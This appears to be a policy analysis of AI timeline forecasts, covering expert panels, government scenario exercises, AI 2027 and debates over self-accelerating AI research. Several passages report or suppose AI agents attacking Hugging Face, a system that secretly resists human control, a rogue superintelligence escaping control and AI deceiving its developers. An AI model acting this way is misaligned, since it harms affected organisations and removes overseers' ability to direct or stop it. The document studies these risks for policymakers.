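The IPCC gets most of its political authority from having governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings afterwards. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel gives governments that role, and it would be hard to add without more delay. An IPCC assessment cycle takes about six years. Its main findings remain usable for that long because the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rises by less than 1% a year, whereas a quantity that doubles every four months would double 18 times in six years.

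The evidence on AI also differs from the evidence on climate. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without industry's permission, while much of the best evidence about AI progress is inside a few companies. Physics constrains climate models, but no comparable theory links computation to what an AI system will be able to do.

### The UN and EU panels

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025. The following February it appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The EU's panel has the narrower job of helping the European AI Office enforce the AI Act. The European Commission asked for candidates in June 2025 and announced its choice almost a year later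 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 30 writers, with guidance from over 100 experts | 40 members | 60 members |
| Selection | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel | General Assembly appoints members for three years | Commission appoints members for two years, at least four-fifths from the EU and associated countries |
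| Final word on the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus | The panel, when it issues an alert |
| Output by early December 2026 | Interim report, two full editions, two updates | Preliminary report and one thematic brief | No publicly known alert |

The UN panel covers many subjects besides the pace of AI, including health, education, human rights and culture, and it says little about dates. In its preliminary report, the panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks AI could complete doubled every four to seven months (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). If that continues, the panel writes, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, which is too vague to be much help in planning a budget.

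The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, about ten weeks after the event it examined, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A large international panel can evidently work quickly when it has one event to examine. The members found that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. They did not predict severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

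The September brief appears to reverse the February conclusion of Bengio and colleagues that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Part of the difference is in how the term was defined. In February it meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The September brief set a lower bar, that people could not reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An official who compared only the two conclusions would overestimate how far expert opinion had moved.

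The brief also came close to recommending policy, which the UN panel had promised not to do. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, the members argue that governments should not wait for science to explain such incidents fully before they introduce new protections. In November Secretary-General António Guterres went further and asked member states to set up a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

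Consensus can also affect how a panel describes its subject. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's definition of AI doesn't mention the people who develop and train it. He is concerned about accountability, but the omission also matters for timelines, because it can make the pace of AI look like a natural process when it depends partly on what companies decide to spend, train and release.

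The EU panel is the only one of the three with a formal power to trigger government action. It can request information and alert the AI Office to possible risks at European level, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office can then evaluate the model concerned. Members can issue an alert without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, as long as they agree that a particular model may be dangerous. But an alert about an existing model gives much less notice than a forecast, so it cannot replace a forecast when a policy takes years to prepare.

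### Twenty-two authors whom nobody appointed

Experts can also form a group without being asked. In September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They included Bengio, Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Press accounts differed on how near they thought it was. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give no date for one. Their main statements about timing are more limited:

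- AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.
- Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.
- The productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but those from newer systems are "likely approaching" it.

The threshold is the point at which AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more human labour or computing power. The authors consider crossing it necessary for a software-driven explosion, but that would not prove that one had begun.

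The 2028 date comes from extending the faster trend in METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, that rate gives a 50% horizon of about four working years by mid-2028, so "months-long" is a cautious estimate. At the older rate of a doubling every seven months, the horizon would be about six working weeks. The forecast does not include a success rate for such projects.

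Whether full automation would then lead to an explosion depends on two opposing effects. Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers, but new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues model the growth rate of software quality, A, as

growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and fades if it is less. Historical data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

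This result is fragile. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. If r were 0.73 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last. The calculation also starts only after full automation and leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that growth in computing power may have inflated the historical estimates of r.

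Unlike the government panels, the group recommends policies. It wants governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, placing independent auditors inside some companies, and preparing ways to pause automated research. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that would have to comply, so their support is more informative than a campaigner's.

However, a group that chooses its own members can agree on a stronger message because people who disagree need not join. The February report had to take account of comments from people such as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change society slowly. The September paper did not, and it also drew on newer evidence, so an official cannot tell how much of its greater urgency comes from events and how much from the choice of authors.

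The paper is also not an independent check on the official panels. Six of its 22 authors worked on the February report, and two more were informal reviewers. Bengio led that report, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the paper. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, he was also the only speaker who represented neither a country nor the industry when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September. A ministry that cites all four sources is therefore relying partly on the same person each time.

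### Can a range this wide help an official?

Two officials could read in a report that AI progress by 2030 may be anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration, and one could give acceleration a 2% chance while the other gives it 40%. Both estimates are consistent with the report, so neither official can use it to decide whether an expensive safeguard is worth buying.

The best defence of the panels' wide range is that it accurately reflects how much experts disagree, which a single year would hide. The range can still rule out bad arguments, and it contradicts both the European Commission's confidence that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 and the White House adviser's claim that imminent AGI had effectively been proven wrong. Officials can also cite it without seeming to side with a company or a campaign. The range matters most to governments without their own testers. The UN panel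 finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

Climate policy offers some support for this defence. In 1990, and again in 2013, the IPCC put the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 without waiting for a narrower range. But every value in that range meant warming, and by 2013 the IPCC had judged the range at least 66% likely to contain the true value. The range for AI has no probability attached and includes a plateau, which would make some of the preparations unnecessary.

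A panel could keep its agreed text and add a secret ballot. Each member would give a probability for stagnation, slower progress, continued rapid progress and acceleration by 2030, and the panel would publish all the answers without names. Members would not have to agree, and repeating the ballot every six months would show whether opinions were changing. The ballot would have the same weaknesses as any survey. Many of the UN panel's members are experts in subjects other than AI progress, so the panel could report its technical specialists' answers separately.

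## Scenarios and exercises

The expert panels gave officials a range of outcomes for 2030, from a plateau to rapid acceleration. A scenario assumes one outcome in such a range and works out what would follow. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that AI can do most remote office work by 2030. A scenario writer would assume that it can, then ask what happens to income tax receipts and whether the finance ministry has a plan. The scenario can expose a missing plan even if its events never happen, but it isn't evidence that they will.

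Foresight teams usually build scenarios from a few factors that are important and hard to predict. They describe plausible extremes for each factor, combine them in every possible way, discard the combinations that make no sense, and write up the most instructive of the rest.

### Britain's five versions of 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the scenarios that the office developed with more than 70 experts in 2023. For the 2023 set, the team used five factors with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It tested every extreme against every other and cut the list to 13 combinations, and the experts then voted to select five.

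The new version, published in June 2026, has six factors:

- how capable AI becomes
- how many companies and countries build the best models, and who can use them
- whether AI stays under control, and how well attackers exploit it
- how widely people and businesses use it, and how much freedom they give it
- whether it replaces workers or helps them
- how far countries cooperate

The team scores each factor from 1 to 5 and combines the scores into five scenarios:

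| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Jobs and growth | Safety and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little extra growth; losses mostly in junior roles | Defences generally keep pace with attacks |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Modest growth; considerable job losses | Open models spread and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | A boom, with many new jobs | Allies share safety standards but struggle to check compliance |
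| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Recession-level unemployment; profits go overseas | AI generally acts as intended |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Fast growth with even higher unemployment | The leading system secretly resists human control |

AI is about equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but the economic results are nearly opposite. In Transformation Economy, only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, and the fall in consumer spending cancels almost all the growth that AI was expected to bring. A treasury could therefore know exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 and still not know which economy to budget for.

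The Government Office for Science treated the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope, but it still made some judgements about likelihood. It lists continued improvement in AI as a finding, and even its lowest capability score means AI substantially better than today's. An official who used only these scenarios would never test a policy against a halt in progress.

Departments can use the scenarios to test existing policies. They can also use them for backcasting, which means choosing a future they want and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Another option is to add a shock, such as the failure of safety checks that ministers had relied on. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that each department can add its own policy and see what changes.

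The office also asks departments how they would know which future was approaching. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why this is difficult. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI systems still act unexpectedly but do limited damage, so the attack is evidence against that part of the scenario. It is much weaker evidence that AI is about to take off, because security and capability are separate factors.

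The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for a study and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. It assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This makes sense for finding out where advanced AI would strain the health service. But it leaves out both scenarios in which progress slows, and a health ministry can also be hurt by expecting too much of AI, as Hinton's 2016 advice about radiologists showed.

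### The OECD's four trajectories

The British team varied the world around AI as well as AI itself, whereas *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the technology. It is a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and does not represent the OECD's official views.

Some of their uncertainties concern methods. More computation may or may not keep improving AI, training on problems with checkable answers may or may not help with other work, and AI may or may not learn to build up skills after its release. Others concern the supply of computing power, data and better algorithms, and how much AI itself speeds up AI research. The scenarios also come with rough figures for the software tasks that AI would complete half the time, based on METR's measurements:

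| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Task length in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the existing rate, every seven months | 24 days | Computer chips over five decades |
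| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The "days" here are 24 hours long, which is easy to miss. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles eight times between late 2025 and mid-2030, growing from GPT-5's 2.3 hours or so to roughly 580 hours. That is 24 full days, or about three and a half months of working time. An official who assumed eight-hour days would underestimate the scenario's horizon by a factor of three.

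Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and software progress has since been faster than in their slower scenarios. By February 2026, when the paper came out, the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, three times the level at which progress stalls in one of them. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, close to the 48 hours that the Progress Slows scenario gives for mid-2030. Progress could still stop at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for a plateau that begins in 2027.

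AI could also keep advancing quickly in software while lagging elsewhere. To describe such uneven progress, the paper scores AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, with 5 as roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Each scenario has two variants with uneven scores or a different end point. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems become creative and good at checking their own reasoning, but tend to fail at tasks that require them to retain what they learn.

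Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they consider the evidence too uncertain, and they ask policymakers to consider the full range of scenarios. However, the nine experts they interviewed expected AI abilities in 2030 that matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, though all of them thought a wide range was plausible. An official who treats the four scenarios as equally likely is therefore ignoring some evidence, though not much, because nine people is a small group and one of them, Yoshua Bengio, also leads or co-chairs two of the expert panels.

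### A workshop in Ottawa

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, tried scenarios directly with officials. On 26 March 2025 it held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the design and results in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

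The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios for 2030:

- *AI Stall*: AI is barely better than in 2025, but easier to control.
- *Precarious Precipice*: AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but society depends on it in ways that make it vulnerable.
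- *Hypercompetition*: two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- *Hyperpower*: only one does.
- *Rogue ASI*: nobody can control the superintelligence that someone has built.

The overall finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. The choice of scenarios strongly influenced this finding. Superintelligence appears in six of the 30 combinations (20%) but in three of the five chosen scenarios (60%). The organisers say they preferred extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. They included superintelligence under human control, which they thought highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it. The selection therefore does not imply that superintelligence by 2030 is more likely than not.

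The workshop is better evidence about preparation. In case a superintelligence escapes control, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that countries agree on plans to isolate or destroy the data centre where it runs. If that fails, governments might have to shut down much of the internet, so essential services would need paper records or isolated computers to keep running. A government can check now whether it has such plans, and if it has none, that is a gap in its preparation however likely it is to need them.

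Whether closing the gap is worthwhile does depend on how likely advanced AI is to arrive soon. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to have plans. The argument is sound for inexpensive measures such as an emergency plan. It is less convincing for their most ambitious proposal, which is to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. That would be a very large sacrifice if the danger turned out to be remote, and they gave the 5% figure only as an illustration.

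### The Pentagon's steering committee

The AI Futures Steering Committee, which focuses on AGI, is a standing group with similar work. The US Congress ordered the Pentagon to set it up by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. It is separate from the AI Futures Project.

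Under the act, the committee must analyse the likely path of AI towards AGI, which is a forecasting task. It must also work out how the armed forces would adopt such systems, keep humans able to override them and respond to an adversary that had them, which is closer to scenario work. Senior officers are well placed to judge whether the forces are ready, but they have no special skill in predicting when AGI will arrive, so the committee would do well to take the dates in its January 2027 report from several outside sources.

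### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that attracted the most attention in Washington, came from outside government. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next, and drew on comments from more than 100 people. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments or companies and react to unfolding events. Co-author Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

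In the story, a fictional American company automates coding in early 2027 and then AI research, while China steals one of its models and races to catch up. In one ending, the race continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its systems, which leaves a small group with enormous power.

AI 2027 uses that year because its authors thought it was about the most likely single year, not because they thought the events would probably happen by then. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 48% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of it is only 28%, and the median is 2029. A single scenario has to pick one date, and some people see that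 date in the title without ever seeing the distribution.

Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. The scenario warns against a race, but it had evidently not persuaded him that the United States could safely leave one. The interview is good evidence that the scenario reached him, but not that it changed his policy.

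Marcus called AI 2027 science fiction, which fairly describes its form, but unlike most fiction it contains dated predictions that people can check. Its authors checked them in early 2026 and estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to "more like 75%". In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. That would take 35 months at 65% of the pace, until about March 2028, or 31 months at 75%, until about November 2027.

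These dates assume that events will keep lagging the predictions by the same proportion. The people who made the predictions also graded them, and the measurable ones for 2025 were the easy part of the scenario. Accurate predictions about benchmarks and revenue give an official little evidence about whether an AI would deceive its developers in 2027 or how China would respond.

### When a story becomes a prediction

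Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is about 11%. People tend not to judge scenarios this way. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, but the second group's estimate was about three times as high.

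People make similar errors when they repeat scenarios. The Ottawa workshop's finding was about "the possibility" of AGI or superintelligence within five years. RAS-NSA's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, a Canadian commentary, omits that qualifier and says governments must prepare "for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". News coverage of AI 2027 mistook the year in the title for the authors' median forecast.

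The worry is therefore justified for reporting. It is harder to show that a vivid scenario has led a government into a bad decision, and Vance's answer suggests that officials can take a story seriously without accepting its lesson. Writing several scenarios helps because readers can't easily believe them all. But readers may still treat the middle one as the forecast or, like the health department, drop those that seem less relevant.

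Adding probabilities would correct some of these mistakes but cause others. If the British team had given Take-Off a 5% chance, many departments would probably have skipped it, although it is the scenario for which they are least prepared. A workable compromise is to run the exercise before handing out the probabilities. Officials would list what they lack in each scenario without knowing which ones the forecasters consider likely, then use the probabilities only to decide which gaps to spend money on closing.

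## Why experts with the same evidence give different dates

Experts often disagree about AI even when they use the same definition and look at the same data. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. In a mild example from April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the same milestone with the same model, and their medians were two years apart.

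Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of that RAND review, and its human authors directed, checked and revised the text. This may be why it contains two definitions of HLMI. But Kokotajlo and the much more sceptical Arvind Narayanan both gave feedback, so people on both sides of the disagreement read the review's account of it.

Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, how quickly AGI would spread through the economy, and how much AI research would speed up once AI does it.

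### Whether current methods are enough

As developers add computation and data, their models' errors fall at a predictable rate. These "scaling laws" have held through several tenfold increases in scale, and people who expect today's methods to reach AGI see no reason in principle why they should fail at the next one. If these people are right, reaching AGI will mostly take money, chips and gradual improvement.

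Their opponents mostly accept the trend but doubt that it leads to AGI. LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of how the world works and so cannot plan or reason about causes as people do. Some sceptics also say that current systems could not invent the methods that would replace them. If so, automating research with today's methods would not overcome these limits.

Benchmarks are a poor way to decide between these views because both sides expect scores to keep rising. Some results also fit either view. For example, researchers had reported that certain abilities appear suddenly as models grow, but many of these jumps disappear when answers are scored on a finer scale than right or wrong. This weakens the case for sudden leaps, but it also fits the steady improvement that believers in scaling would predict.

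According to Sarma and colleagues, a better test is how models from training runs costing $10 billion or more handle tasks unlike anything in their training. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a model is reasoning about a new problem or recombining old examples, so the two camps could also disagree about the result.

### How quickly AI would spread

People who expect rapid change argue that a highly capable system could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems. Others expect regulators, liability, reorganisation, the need for physical machinery and public opposition to slow change, however capable the system is.

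The measured effects of AI on work are uneven so far. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a METR trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

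Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the slow view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them and reorganising work around them. Only the first can move as fast as benchmark scores improve. They note that in August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect further delay where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, and think the whole transformation will take decades.

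The main objection is that a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work needed to adopt it, whereas electricity could not rewire a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies and regulators would still decide how much to let AI do unsupervised. Their answer is plausible for hospitals and banks, but much less so for an AI company's own research, where the developer is also the user and needs few permissions.

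### When AI does the research

The earliest forecasts usually depend on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a "reproduction number", much as epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease.

Suppose a company makes an improvement worth 10 points on some scale, and the better AI helps its researchers find another half as large in the next development cycle. If this pattern continues, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each gain were instead 1.2 times the last, the gains would be 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they would keep growing until something else ran out. The ratio of each gain to the last is the reproduction number, and the dividing line between these two cases is 1. Even the weaker loop doubles the original gain, so AI can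 speed up research considerably without causing an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the real loop by splitting it into three links:

1. *From research effort to better algorithms.* Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling one has meant doubling the other.
2. *From better algorithms to more capable AI.* Their figures imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
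3. *From more capable AI back to research effort.* They have almost no direct evidence on this.

Because ideas become harder to find, on these figures a company whose efficiency has doubled needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. The loop sustains itself only if the extra 4.5 points double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

To see whether AI is near that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Anthropic staff later reported working four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the feedback loop a strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that feedback was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though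 it appeared to be strengthening.

They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and with those numbers the loop would have to become roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gives an overlapping estimate of 5 to 10 times.

Newer reports from staff would support the opposite conclusion. The Indian Express reports that by October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher, and research effort really had doubled, the loop would be above the threshold. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated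 these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Small changes in an unmeasured number can move the answer from "far off" to "already happening". In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop above 1 might also not stay there. AI could speed up the parts of research that are easy to check until the other parts limit overall progress. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, further work can at most double its speed. Naam adds that running more AI agents in parallel helps solve problems faster but soon stops helping with harder ones (Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*).

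Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. A weak feedback loop today would not rule this out, because people still do much of the research.

### One report, several readings

METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave both sides new data. It put the company's recent pace at about twice its earlier one, and METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he was more careful and put the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

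Sceptics can find support in the same assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's, who had seen it, were unsure what to make of it.

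People draw different conclusions from such data partly because they disagree about which figure matters. According to Naam, a chart from Anthropic has AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none of them entirely by itself. People who expect AI to soon take over the last human contributions, as it did the earlier ones, will focus on the 90%, while those who think the last contributions are the hard part will focus on the zero. METR's view has something of both. It concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training alone, but that the pace could increase further, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

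People also disagree about how closely AI research resembles other fields where AI has advanced. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it to follow mathematics, where models went within about three years from unreliable addition to a claimed solution of a famous open problem (Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). Naam accepts that AI is becoming superhuman at parts of mathematics, but he thinks AI research resembles mathematics less closely, because in mathematics computers can check proofs almost perfectly and generate unlimited practice problems.

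### What happens when opponents talk

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could narrow such differences. It brought together 22 people for eight weeks in spring 2023. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, debated them, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

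The two groups' forecasts barely changed. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics), so different timelines do not explain the gap. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and how quickly. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

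One of the most useful future observations the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude before 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But they expected the answer to narrow the gap between them, roughly twenty percentage points, by only about one point. If an event alarms both groups equally, the gap stays the same. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is relevant but does not settle the question, because breaking into a company's systems does not show that the agents could survive an attempt to shut them down.

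In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several AI 2027 authors published a list of points they agreed on in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that it will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that strong AGI may not arrive this decade, and that AI could master most existing benchmarks while still failing at mundane tasks. On policy, both sides wanted transparency, audits and governments able to follow what AI companies are doing, and agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

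The statement shows that the two camps' expectations for the next few years overlap more than their reputations suggest. This overlap makes policy agreement easier, but it also means an official could not tell from several more years of ordinary progress which camp is right.

### What new data could settle by 2028

The dispute over AI research is the most likely to narrow, because much of the missing evidence already exists inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of computing power, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. McCandlish has said that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of the pace. If figures from several companies showed the loop above 1, Naam's estimate would be hard to defend. If Anthropic's progress instead slowed to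 its old rate during 2027, the recent acceleration would look more like a single jump. Neither result would show how long a strong loop could last.

Larger training runs should provide some evidence on whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. If models trained with far more computation still did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, that would seriously weaken the view that scaling alone will produce AGI. Good results would weaken LeCun's case, though sceptics could still name abilities that the models lacked.

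The dispute over how quickly AI spreads is much harder to settle by 2028. Company surveys will show how fast businesses adopt the AI they can buy, but the argument for rapid change is about future systems that could remove the obstacles to adoption. Slow adoption through 2028 would be consistent with both views. Until such systems exist, an expert has to assume either that they will spread much as electricity did or that they will be different, and that assumption can shift the expert's forecast of large economic effects by decades.

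## Choosing policies when the date is uncertain

An official can accept that AGI may be close and still have no way to act on that belief. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security specialists, most of whom expected AGI by 2032. Respondents said no institution had a way to act on a sign that people were losing control of AI.

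### What officials do with forecasts

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey from 30 April to 15 July 2026. It invited 350 people through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions. Of the 111 who completed the survey, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The researchers used a convenience sample, asking people they could reach instead of drawing names at random. The sample probably contains too many people with a special interest in AI, since 85% of respondents deal with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, wants a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

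The survey's median date for AGI was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say these dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but they cite only the AI Futures Project and Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI". Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose expert panel gave a median of 2050. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because the survey asked about human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains and set no limit on cost.

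DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported the survey for the news site Nextgov. Of the respondents, 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10% or more. The median estimate was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

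The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), emphasised a different result. It said that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave figures for both the risk and their limit, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of the full sample. Only about 25 of them put the risk clearly above their limit, and the other nine or so gave the same range for both answers.

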